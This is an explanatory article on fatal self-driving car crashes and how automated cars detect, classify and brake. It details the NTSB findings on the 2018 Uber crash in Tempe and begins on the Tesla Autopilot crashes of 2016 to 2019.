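# Fatal self-driving car crashes, incomplete training data and wrong automated decisions

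## How an automated car decides, and how its crashes are investigated

A computer steers, accelerates and brakes an automated car for all or part of a journey. Engineers prepare the software for the traffic they expect, partly by writing rules and partly by training statistical models on recorded examples. The car can also meet things on the road that nobody recorded or wrote a rule for, and the software must still choose how to respond.

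In several well-documented fatal crashes, the automated car carried on as if the road ahead were clear. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the first fatal crash of a partly automated car happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The problem has continued in newer cars. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes or had failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

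### From sensor to brake

Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car in the same lane. Cameras supply images of the cyclist. Many automated cars also have radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and some have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. No sensor works well in all conditions. Water droplets in heavy rain interfere with lidar, and sun glare overexposes cameras (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). Designers therefore combine the sensors' readings, which engineers call sensor fusion.

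Next, in detection, software marks a patch of the image, or a cluster of radar or lidar returns, as an object. Classification then gives the object one label from a fixed list, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, with a score for how well the label fits. Many current detectors do both in a single pass. The software discards anything that scores below a minimum set by the designers. In experiments with stop signs, Vassilev and colleagues set this minimum at 0.20 and counted anything lower as zero. Under such a rule, the software would discard a cyclist who scores 0.19 rather than pass the detection to later stages as uncertain.

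Path prediction uses the object's label to estimate where it will be over the next few seconds, so a wrong label tends to produce a wrong forecast. A bicycle will probably keep moving along the lane, perhaps swinging out around a parked car, while a pedestrian may cross and a road sign will stay where it is. The planning software then chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing to the cyclist's speed or overtaking with a wide gap, and the control software converts this into a steering angle and brake pressure.

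All of this takes time, during which the car keeps moving. Vassilev and colleagues use a simple formula for a comfortable stop, where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road:

stopping distance in metres = (*s* × *r*) / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient *f* = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). At 70 mph, with the same reaction time, it would need about 99 metres on a dry road. Each additional second the software takes to decide adds 13 metres at 30 mph and 31 metres at 70 mph.

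Engineers usually train the detection and classification stages on labelled examples. People draw boxes around the objects in a very large number of images and label each one, and a training program adjusts the network until its output matches their labels. Path-prediction models often learn from recordings of how road users moved, though some cars rely on simple physics. Planning and braking use more hand-written rules, such as how much room to leave a bicycle or how certain the system must be before it brakes.

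That last rule balances false alarms, in which the car reacts to a hazard that is not there, against misses, in which it fails to react to a real one. The balance matters most for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, because braking hard for a false alarm on a motorway endangers the traffic behind. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can produce false detections from an overpass or a bridge abutment. Manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking when radar alone indicates a stationary vehicle, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). This reduces false alarms but causes more misses, including failures to brake for stopped cars.

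Some newer systems are not divided into stages. Their makers train a single network to turn camera images into steering and speed, largely by having it imitate recorded human driving. Engineers then don't have to write a list of object types or a rule for overtaking cyclists. But in one respect the system depends more on examples, because the network must learn from recordings how to respond to objects as well as how to recognise them. Investigators also have a harder job after a crash, because there may be no separate labelling step where they can check whether the network misidentified the cyclist.

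### Three kinds of gap

A car can be unprepared for what is in front of it in more than one way, and the repairs differ.

The classifier's list may have no type for the object, for example if the cyclist is towing a canoe on a trailer. The classifier may then label the whole thing as a vehicle, split it into a bicycle and something else, or discard it because no label scores high enough. A standard classifier has no "none of these" option, and its scoring can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

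A network that has learned to recognize bicycles from a million daylight photographs can still miss one in fog, because the object is familiar but the condition is rare. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five widely used detection models on stop signs in a driving simulator, varying the weather, the time of day and the objects that partly hid the sign. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, harmed performance most. Performance also fell with distance and when bad weather was combined with a partly hidden sign. The team used models already trained on a general collection of photographs and used real road footage only as a qualitative check, so the results are better evidence for which conditions cause trouble than for how often a production car would fail in them.

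The system may also recognise a hazard but have no suitable response. For example, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, not to slow for a detected stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because of false alarms and the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. Above that speed, only emergency braking or the driver can slow the car for a stationary vehicle.

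More footage can help with a rare condition. For a missing object type, someone must also add the type to the list and label examples of it. More images will not change a hand-written rule that forbids braking. A car can also slow down when its models disagree about what they detect, so Vassilev and colleagues go too far when they call training on data for every possible road condition the only known way to mitigate the models' weakness with unfamiliar objects. They set out to measure this kind of disagreement themselves. They add that training for every condition is in principle very hard to finish, because collecting and labelling the data is expensive and complete coverage is out of reach.

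### Who is supposed to be watching

When an automated system fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist's survival depends partly on the person in the driver's seat, whose duties vary with the kind of system. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation in levels from 0 to 5, and American regulators have adopted its scale. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a Level 2 system as one that can control steering and speed at the same time under some circumstances, while the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, are therefore driver assistance, even when the driver has little to do with their hands.

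Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system asks. At Level 4, no one has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, as were those Cruise ran until 2024. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, but no one has built one.

Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A robotaxi's domain may be certain districts of one city. The limits of driver assistance can be much looser. The hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise works only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, but the hands-on version is not restricted by road type, according to the NTSB.

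The SAE standard describes a Level 2 system as capable of only limited detection and response. When such a system misses a stopped car, it may be working as its makers intended, and safety depends on the driver noticing the car. People do this badly, partly because of automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention when supervising a system that usually works. Hours pass in which watching the road makes no difference to the outcome, and drivers start looking at a phone or a navigation screen. The NTSB found overreliance and complacency in its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes at Culver City and Mountain View in California and at Delray Beach in Florida, and again in the two Ford crashes of 2024.

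Crash statistics show little evidence that a Level 2 system's steadiness makes up for the driver's lost attention. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which the NTSB cites, compared cars from two manufacturers with and without Level 2 systems. All the cars had crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking, and those with Level 2 did not crash less often. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the finding may not apply to newer designs, but it gives little reason to treat Level 2 as a safety feature.

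The word "testing" can make these duties unclear. In its narrower sense, it means that a company runs its own vehicle on public roads with a safety driver, a paid employee who supervises the system and takes over when it fails. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a test vehicle of this kind. Its system never classified her as a pedestrian. NHTSA counts such a prototype as an ADS whether or not a safety driver is aboard, because it classifies a system by what it is meant to do when fully developed.

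Companies also release unfinished software to their customers and call it "beta", as Tesla did for several years with Full Self-Driving. The customer usually has no training as a test driver but is still legally the driver of a vehicle with Level 2 assistance. Beta releases and testing with safety drivers both give the developer experience of situations missing from its data, and both are affected by driver complacency. The company can choose its safety drivers, their routes and the length of their shifts, and it can discipline an employee who looks away. With customers, it can rely only on the warnings and monitoring that it builds into the car.

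### Who produces the evidence

In the United States, most of the detailed public evidence about these crashes comes from the NTSB. Its investigators collect vehicle data, road measurements and interviews, reconstruct the sequence of events, and propose a probable cause for the Board to adopt. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for completing an investigation; the report on the Ford crashes of February and March 2024 is dated 31 March 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the proceedings are not meant to determine rights, liabilities or blame, so a finding of probable cause is not a verdict of guilt. The agency can recommend changes but cannot compel a manufacturer to make them, because it has, as it told Congress, "no authority to regulate the transportation industries".

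The NTSB can designate outside organisations and companies as parties to an investigation. This gives it access to expertise, but also makes it depend partly on what a manufacturer can explain about its own software. The NTSB says it investigates only about 60 rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents a year in total, so its reports can show in detail how particular cars failed, but not how often cars fail in that way.

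NHTSA is the regulator, and it can open a defect investigation and require a recall. It has no performance standard specifically for automated driving systems. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data to help develop the first such standard, according to *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton.

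Since 2021 NHTSA has also ordered companies to report crashes. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and at least one of the following happened: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the list also includes a vehicle having to be towed away. NHTSA warns in the order of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

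The resulting database is less complete than the order suggests, because a company can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford filed 35 reports on Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB found that 16 of them originated with the driver or the driver's representative and only two with data transmitted by the car. It concluded that NHTSA's collection is probably not comprehensive. Differences in crash counts between manufacturers may therefore reflect how well each one hears about its crashes. NHTSA also acknowledges on its data page that companies had reported some Level 2 systems as ADS and some ADS as Level 2.

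Companies disclose some of the remaining information in recall filings, safety reports and public statements, and they usually decide how much to say. Even in the mandatory crash reports, a company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. These items would help most in judging whether the car had encountered a situation it was not prepared for.

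Federal rules do not require cars with Level 2 systems to record what the automation was doing, so the evidence varies between car models. With good recordings, investigators can establish to a fraction of a second what the software detected, what label it assigned and whether it braked. Companies almost never publish their training sets, so claims that the training data lacked examples of the object are nearly always inferences from that behaviour.

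## Tempe, 2018: the Uber test car that never classified a pedestrian as a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo XC90 struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had added its own automated driving system (ADS) to a production vehicle. Uber was testing the system on public roads with a paid safety driver at the wheel, and it worked only on routes that the company had mapped in advance.

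The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph limit, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow, so the car was inside its operational design domain. Herzberg had set out from the median, on the car's left, and was walking towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres further north.

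### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if it could not identify them, "other." It combined readings from a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and several cameras. After the crash, Uber gave investigators the software's recorded output. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). "Static" means the software predicted the object would not move.

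| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left lane | Plans to slow gently for a right turn ahead |
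| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object on its right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
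| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car's drop from 44.8 to 39 mph had little or nothing to do with Herzberg. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the planning software had prepared to slow for a right turn at the next junction. The recordings do not show whether the slowdown planned in the last 0.2 seconds had begun before the safety driver took over.

The car detected the pedestrian early enough. Its radar first registered her at about 107 metres, and its lidar at a calculated distance of about 99 metres, close to its stated limit of just over 100 metres. The system reported no sensor faults. The cameras probably helped less, since she becomes visible in the automated driving system's forward video only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB does not establish why the system's classification of her kept changing. A person walking beside a bicycle has the outline of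 part pedestrian and part bicycle, which may have contributed.

### How the changing labels hid her movement

A self-driving car can misclassify an object and still avoid hitting it. A human driver who sees a dark shape moving steadily across the road can brake without knowing what it is. Uber's software had the measurements it needed to do something similar, but its path-prediction rules kept discarding them.

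The software gave most labelled objects a goal, meaning the movement typical of that type of object in that place. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of travelling along the lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate possible paths. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, as though a new object had appeared. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

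These rules explain the sequence in the table. At 4.2 seconds the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", which left the software with no history, so it predicted that the object would stay still. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough to produce a short history. The software combined this with the goal for a vehicle and predicted travel along the left lane. Herzberg had just stepped into that lane, but she was walking across it. For the next second or so the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and each switch erased the short history. When the label became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the software again predicted that the object would stay still, and at 2.5 seconds it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane.

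Judging from the lane widths, she walked roughly 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 metres per second. A straight line through her positions over just two seconds would have pointed into the car's lane. But in a tenth of a second she moved only about 16 centimetres, too little to outweigh the software's assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

The prediction made 1.5 seconds before impact was especially harmful. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, and the software had changed her label back to "other". It predicted that she would stay still, so it planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards. After 0.3 seconds, the software changed the label back to "bicycle" and predicted a path that covered the car's lane, but there was no longer room to steer around her.

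The NTSB gives no engineering reason for discarding the position history. One plausible reason is that a sudden change of label can mean the tracking software has confused two nearby objects, in which case the old positions would belong to the other object. But Uber could have kept the positions and given them less weight.

Unlike a standard classifier, Uber's could label an object "other" when it did not recognise it, and it did so several times in this crash. The planning rules treated an unidentified object in the road as less of a concern than an identified one, so the label did not make the car more careful. This complicates the common account that such failures occur because a classifier cannot mark an object as unrecognised.

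### Was the car unable to see jaywalkers?

The car tracked Herzberg, under one label or another, for 5.6 seconds, so the common claim that it could not see jaywalkers is wrong about detection. The claim also oversimplifies what the software could predict. It probably comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the same investigation. The *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

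According to the same document, the software gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, but it could still predict their path from their observed speed and direction if it continually detected them as a pedestrian. The NTSB confirms in its final report that such a path could include crossing the road between junctions. The software might therefore have correctly predicted the path of an empty-handed person on foot on the same stretch of road, if it had labelled them correctly from the start.

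Herzberg did not benefit from this, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The factual sections of both documents attribute the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. If that is true, her location affected both her classification and the prediction of her path. But the final report's analysis treats the failures as separate: the software did not identify her, did not keep her history when the label changed, and had no jaywalking goal to assign her. This account fits the described design better, since a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks would be pointless if the software could never label anyone there a pedestrian.

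Uber could have closed the jaywalking gap by adding one more goal to the list, but that goal would not have helped Herzberg while the system was switching her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted a collision, and a separate set of rules took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.71 *g*) or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually.

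In an emergency, the ADS delayed its planned braking for one second to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver time to take over. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It told the NTSB that it was concerned false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The concern was reasonable for unfinished software, because needless hard braking could have caused more rear-end collisions. Another vehicle ran into the back of the test car in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018.

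If the danger remained after that second, the ADS calculated whether braking within both limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake fully to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Together, these rules made hard braking unlikely for a real hazard that stayed in the car's path. An emergency, by definition, required more braking than the limits allowed. A second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder, so the collision could become avoidable only if the object moved away or the software revised its forecast. In most other cases the outcome depended on the safety driver, but the ADS gave no alert when the suppression began. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

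These calculations use the published speeds and limits to find the last moment when the car could have stopped within its own braking limits. The NTSB did not report these results. The car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or about 20 m/s. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s².

- Distance covered while the braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.7 metres
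- Speed at the end of the build-up: 20 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.1 m/s
- Distance from there to a standstill: 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres
- Total stopping distance: about 42 metres

At 20 m/s the car covered 42 metres in about 2.1 seconds. The NTSB places it 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, when a correct forecast would have left ample room for a controlled stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was only about 22 metres away, based on the recorded speeds. Its last opportunity to stop within the limits came between those two points, while the software had Herzberg labelled as a bicycle. That was probably the closest it came to a correct label, but it wrongly predicted that she would ride along the next lane.

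Tempe police determined that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 *g* on that stretch of road. At that rate it would need about 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph, slightly less than the distance left when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time, but a much slower impact was physically possible.

If the ADS had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the one-second delay, but kept its limits on maximum deceleration and jerk (how quickly deceleration can increase), it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the deceleration would still have been building up. If the jerk limit had also been 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph with the same maximum deceleration. By this estimate, the jerk limit mattered more than the delay, although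 the delay has attracted more attention.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's automated driving system (ADS) took control. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's braking command over the other's if it received both.

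Volvo later simulated how the factory system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the AEB would have activated 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20. Braking delayed the car enough for her to walk clear, so it did not need to stop completely. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph.

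These results come from the system's manufacturer, which modelled the crash assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was travelling at about 43.5 mph when the simulated braking began, but the NTSB gives the upper limit for the pedestrian function as 43 mph. The NTSB also gives the greatest speed reduction for a pedestrian as 28 mph. That is hard to reconcile with an impact below 10 mph, and the NTSB does not explain the difference.

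Independent tests support the broader conclusion, though less precisely. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested a related Volvo with the same generation of technology. Travelling at up to 37 mph, that car avoided an adult crossing its path.

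Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking had a much narrower task than Uber's automated driving system. It only had to detect that someone was about to be in front of the car, not interpret the whole street, and it was designed to brake hard when this happened. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing their capabilities had removed a layer of protection and made testing more dangerous.

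### The safety driver

Uber's written procedures required the safety driver to watch the road with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Video from inside the car shows that Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver that night, often looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. According to the NTSB, she did so for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the previous lap.

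Vasquez looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and ended about 1 second before impact. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that safety drivers used to communicate with the ADS. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

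Tempe police later concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable, although their chief had suggested the day after it that it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving. The dark dashcam video seemed to support her, but the NTSB found that the road was considerably brighter than the video suggests and that nothing blocked the view. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car towards the scene at night could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet (194 metres) from the impact site. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test doesn't show that an attentive driver at normal speed would have noticed the pedestrian at that distance.

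The NTSB accepted that even a careful driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a curve. From 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she was within a driver's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that maximum braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This estimate appears cautious, because the car would still have been about 36 metres from her at the end of that period and would have needed about 22 metres to stop at 0.92 *g*.

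The investigators described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency may not fully explain it, however, because the programme began playing about three minutes before the car entered a public road, so she had chosen to divide her attention before that evening's drive could make her complacent.

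Uber had ways to discover such behaviour but seldom used them. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. When Uber did look, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Those 18 cases should have warned managers that the problem extended beyond one person.

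Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the safety driver, who did it on a tablet, which allowed the company to run more cars with the same staff. The driver now had to look away from the road at times to record events, and no colleague was in the car to notice for how long.

### Fifty thousand earlier runs

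By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. The company therefore knew that people jaywalked, but its software had no goal to assign to pedestrians who did.

It is difficult to blame the death on missing data alone. The published accounts do not describe the examples on which Uber trained its classifier. Those examples may have included few people pushing bicycles at night, and more of them might have produced a steady, correct label. The NTSB calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. But engineers had chosen the rule that discarded an object's history, the treatment of unknown objects as static, and the limits on braking, and more training data alone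 would not have changed those choices.

Repeated driving can also give false reassurance. A fleet can complete a route thousands of times without encountering darkness, a crossing pedestrian, a confusing outline and an inattentive safety driver all at once. In an earlier incident, a car driven by the ADS struck a bent bollard that leaned from a bicycle lane into its path. The NTSB does not say how the software had labelled the bollard. Uber's cars had been at fault in few other collisions. This record could be mistaken for evidence that they were ready for a single safety driver, though it mainly reflected how rarely such dangerous conditions coincided.

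### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had revised most of the rules involved in the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross between junctions. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked to soften an impact even when it could not prevent one. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the earlier arithmetic, this cuts the stopping distance at 44.8 mph from about 42 metres to 32.

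Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on during automated driving. To allow this, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority when both triggered braking. The two companies solved these problems within nine months.

Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. Braking would have begun more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

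The simulation is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran it itself, on a scene that its engineers had every reason to study closely. The new software also included changes beyond those Uber described, so the test cannot show how much each one contributed. It also does not show how the software would respond to a different unfamiliar object. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking, but it had tested this at up to 25 mph, while the original concern about false alarms arose in a fleet that drove at up to 45 mph.

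Uber also changed how it supervised its test drivers. It put two employees back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a safety department, because it had neither a safety division nor a dedicated safety manager when Herzberg died. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation in December 2020.

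### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

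Tests of the pedestrian's blood found a high level of methamphetamine, which can affect perception and judgement. Investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. The street design may also have contributed. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath leading to the road, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

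The NTSB did not mention the software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian in its statement of probable cause. It expected a system under development to make mistakes, and criticised Uber for not managing the danger from known limitations. This is sensible for a test programme, where the safety driver is there because the software is unfinished, but it can understate how much the design demanded of the driver. Uber's rules withheld both the braking and the alert when the emergency began, and relied on a driver whose job made it hard to stay attentive.

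The investigators also examined regulation, because few rules governed tests like this one. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them to, and it published no evaluations of the ones it received. By the time of the report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required companies to submit a written statement only if they tested without a person in the car, so Uber had filed nothing. In November 2019, another company could still have tested there as Uber had.

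The NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing an ADS on public roads, and check whether the plans had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of safety drivers. It asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would manage crash risk and inattention, and to have a group of experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to complete the safety management system it had begun to introduce.

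Some states already had stricter rules. California required a permit and annual reports on how often the ADS disengaged or the safety driver took over. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that the reporting requirement could encourage companies to keep the automation running when it should hand over control. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there had one, and the state had asked each of them for more information before granting it. For tests on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, the state wanted either a second employee in the front or enhanced training for a single safety driver.

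The investigators acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules reduced crashes. Their case for a review before testing rests instead on what a review of Uber's program would probably have found. An outside expert could have found serious weaknesses without examining any training data, by asking Uber how the car would respond to an unidentified object in the road or who would notice if the safety driver stopped watching.

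### The criminal cases

The Maricopa County prosecutor stepped aside because the office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. The case went to the Yavapai County Attorney, who announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the question of the safety driver's liability back for further investigation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had already settled with the company, on undisclosed terms, ten days after the crash.

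In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Because of the plea, no criminal jury heard the evidence about Uber's braking rules or its supervision of safety drivers.

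## Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, 2016 to 2019: obstacles that Tesla's Autopilot did not detect

Three Tesla owners died between 2016 and 2019 while Autopilot, a driver assistance system, was controlling their cars' speed and steering. They were customers, unlike the paid safety driver in Tempe. In Williston and Delray Beach, both in Florida, each car drove under the side of a truck crossing the highway. In Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and towards the end of a concrete barrier. None of the cars braked or gave a collision warning.

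Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which kept to the speed the driver had chosen and slowed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Autosteer, which followed the lane markings. The cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which shared some of Autopilot's sensors but worked whether or not Autopilot was on.

### Williston: a truck across the highway

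On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A at 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit. Automotive Fleet identifies the driver as Joshua Brown, aged 40, of Canton, Ohio. An oncoming truck turned left across his lanes, and the car struck the side of its semitrailer. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the impact sheared off the roof and the car continued for about 277 metres. Passing under the trailer slowed the car so little that the airbags did not deploy until it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

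The weather was clear and the road straight. Once the car came over a rise 345 metres from the point of impact, the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that either of them had time to prevent the crash. By the stopping formula given earlier, a car at 74 mph needs about 109 metres to stop on a dry road if the driver reacts in one second. But for part of those 10.4 seconds the truck was still in or leaving its turning lane, so Brown had less time to see that it was plainly an obstacle.

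Only Tesla could read the car's memory, and it gave investigators 53 recorded variables. None of them indicates that the software registered the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds. The camera images on the memory card came from an unrelated event, so the NTSB could not examine what the camera had captured. These records don't show whether the software never marked the truck as an object or marked it briefly and then discarded it.

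### What the camera and radar could act on

Tesla had designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to recognise slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. A camera normally shows such vehicles from behind. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, said after the crash that manufacturers had designed emergency braking of that generation for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side. It expected to add detection of crossing vehicles from 2018.

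The side of a semitrailer is a long, flat panel with a gap underneath, and it lacks the bumper and pair of lights found on the back. A classifier trained mostly on examples of trucks seen from behind can therefore fail to recognise one from the side. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye published the training examples they used. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

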